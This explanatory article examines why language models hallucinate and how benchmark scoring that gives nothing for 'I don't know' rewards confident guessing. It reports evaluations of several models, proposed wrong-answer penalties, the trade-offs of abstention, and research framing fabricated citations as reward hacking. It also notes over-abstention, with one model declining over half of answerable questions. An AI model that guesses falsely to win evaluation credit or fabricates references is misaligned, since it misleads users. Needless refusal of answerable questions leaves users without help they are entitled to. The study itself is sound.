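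Models also make errors about facts that aren't rare. Published works usually appear in many places, such as reference lists, library catalogues and authors' web pages, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. Miscounted letters have a similar cause, since a model processes DEEPSEEK as four chunks of text rather than eight letters. Better models can fix errors of this kind, and DeepSeek's reasoning model counts the letters correctly by spelling the word out first. But no improvement in the model can recover a birthday that its training text doesn't contain.

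### How scoring rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score (0.01) than an abstention (zero).

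A review of ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards or are influential in their own right found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

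The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the testers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model with a chance *p* of being right, the expected score of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At a chance of 0.8, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.) Giving an abstention *t* points and a wrong answer zero creates the same incentive.

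Benchmarks encourage false answers indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route. People who rate sample answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Models that act as judges also tend to favour longer answers, even when these contain errors.

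To show how accuracy scores can discourage a fix, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models a consistency check in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The first four columns come from their scores, with the wrong-answer shares calculated from the difference between accuracy and net score. The last column is the share of withheld answers that would have been right.

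| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | about 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | about 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | about 23% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not that developers act on it. They could also reject the check because it requires several model calls for each question.

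### Confidence before and after feedback training

GPT-4 provided early evidence that training on human feedback can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For its 2023 technical report, OpenAI used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. It grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. Before the training on human feedback, the two matched closely. For example, options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, the match was significantly worse.

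The same report found that the feedback training did not change GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to signal how reliable an answer was. That loss did not necessarily lead GPT-4 to give more false answers, since the same training greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA.

Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. A perfectly calibrated base model might give every date in the year a probability of 1/365 for an unknown birthday. If it then stated one of those dates, the user would see a confident answer that was almost certainly wrong. To avoid this, the model has to use its uncertainty to decide whether to answer.

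Newer models are still not good at judging how likely their answers are to be right. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, compares models' confidence with their results. In mid-2025, when no reported score was above 30%, most models had a calibration error above 70%. As Kalai and colleagues point out, calibration error is not a hallucination rate. A model that got every question wrong but gave its confidence as 0% each time would have no calibration error.

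Their own SimpleQA experiment more directly tests the decision to answer. They added a line to each question stating how much credit an abstention would earn. With credit equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model that answers only when it is more than 75% likely to be right should score above zero. Without the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of the answers each one gave were right. They also scored below zero with a penalty of 9, so in both cases all four would have done better by abstaining on every question.

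More knowledge can even make it harder for a model to identify the limits of that knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that knows some has to assess whether it knows enough. Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more about little-known real works than about invented ones, which fits this explanation. As models improve, they partly learn some facts that were previously unfamiliar, and these facts are the most likely to produce convincing wrong answers.

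### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely if people use it as a general problem solver. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and that of a function that gives the correct output for every input. They show that no model can learn every function that a computer could calculate.

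*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the argument to diagonalization, a technique from the theory of computation. In outline, one numbers all possible models and questions, then chooses the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

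The proof does not cover how often users would ask those questions. Suzuki and He (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible with enough training data of sufficient quality, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. For example, suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the thirtieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users would encounter a failure only about once in a billion questions.

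Suzuki and He's result requires "enough data", which for birthdays and other facts without a pattern would mean text that covers nearly every fact users ask about. Hallucinations may therefore persist, but the result does show that the inevitability proof can't explain why a particular model is wrong 40% of the time rather than 0.004%. *A comprehensive taxonomy* concludes from the proof that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them, which is sensible advice with or without the proof.

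OpenAI disagrees, saying hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two sides define hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination if a correct answer exists, so their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly. OpenAI agrees with that, and says accuracy will never reach 100% because nobody can determine the answers to some questions.

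A model can avoid hallucinating if it limits what it says. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of limited use as a chatbot. Other theoretical work they cite suggests that language models face a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

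The theorem on pretraining is consistent with this. It applies even if the training text contains many abstentions, because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as the text does, not every time it lacks a fact. A model that did abstain every time would have to depart from the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models.

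Web search makes the argument matter less but doesn't refute it. If a search finds the right page, the birthday is no longer an arbitrary fact. If it finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or abstain, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing. Search also does little to prevent errors that don't come from a missing fact, such as miscounted letters.

### Has different scoring changed the models?

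Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Some Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the main benchmarks, not only special hallucination tests, should include such penalties and state them in the prompt. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often abstains does better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does better when it is low. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains.

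For example, of the two small OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini gets more of SimpleQA right than GPT-5-mini when neither is given instructions about scoring, because GPT-5-mini abstains so often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn no points, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

The four larger models also adjusted when told that an abstention would earn half credit. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18, Grok 4's from 2 to 22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. But these are changes in how existing models respond to a prompt. Users rarely say how harmful a wrong answer would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could do well on such a test and still guess in ordinary conversation.

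It is much less clear whether new scoring has led developers to build different models. Some prominent tests now penalise errors. Horokh and Rizzo note that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, and Artificial Analysis has used one for AA-Omniscience since November 2025. Several later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, abstain far more than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest AA hallucination rates of the large models mentioned here.

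The timing fits, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini before either the 2025 paper or AA-Omniscience appeared, so the company had other reasons to train a model to abstain. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after both and still guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer. Scoring also hasn't moved consistently toward rewarding abstention. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models not to abstain on SimpleQA Verified.

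GPT-5-mini also points to a weakness in the argument about incentives. Developers decide what their own training rewards, even if public leaderboards reward guessing, and OpenAI released a cautious model while accuracy was still the usual headline measure. Blaming the benchmarks is convenient for a company that builds models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The theory also doesn't separate lack of knowledge from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes separating the two by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model has about equally little information in both cases, but the honest response differs. The best direct evidence so far for the role of incentives comes from training experiments on small models. In Song and colleagues' experiments, for example, rewarding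 "I don't know" on unanswerable problems sharply increased abstention.

### What a model loses by abstaining

A model that abstains more gives fewer false answers, but it also withholds some right ones. GPT-5-mini's two SimpleQA runs are a clear example of this trade-off because only the instructions changed between them.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
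| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Guessing added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per hundred questions. Almost any user would prefer the model to abstain, since abstaining avoided nearly ten false answers for each right answer lost.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost more right answers by abstaining. It got 37% of the questions right by default, when it abstained on about a third of them, and 46% when told to guess. If its other answers stayed the same, at least a quarter of the answers it withheld would have been right. The penalty formula can be used to judge whether that is too many. For someone who thinks a false answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold *t* is 50%. By that standard, Claude was right to abstain on these questions as a group. The consistency check also improved all four models in the earlier table by that standard, because no more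 than about a third of the answers the check withheld were right.

No single rate of abstention suits every question, because people with less to lose from a wrong answer might reasonably want the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. Someone trying to remember a film's name can recognise the right title in a list of guesses, so even a 20% chance of success may be useful, whereas 90% may be too low for a drug dose.

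The amount of accuracy that models lose by being more cautious can vary a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more cautious than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience and lost almost no accuracy, which means that its predecessor had been making guesses that were nearly always wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, however, declined more than half of a set of questions that Wikipedia could answer. Users may leave a model that declines that often for a less cautious one.

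These calculations treat an abstention as worth nothing, but it can have value. A model with search can look up the answer when it is uncertain. It can also give a tentative answer labelled as a guess, which tells the user what to check. Kalai and colleagues' scoring has no category for a labelled guess, and SimpleQA's original rules mark it wrong if the guess is wrong, so developers would get little credit under either for making models hedge honestly.
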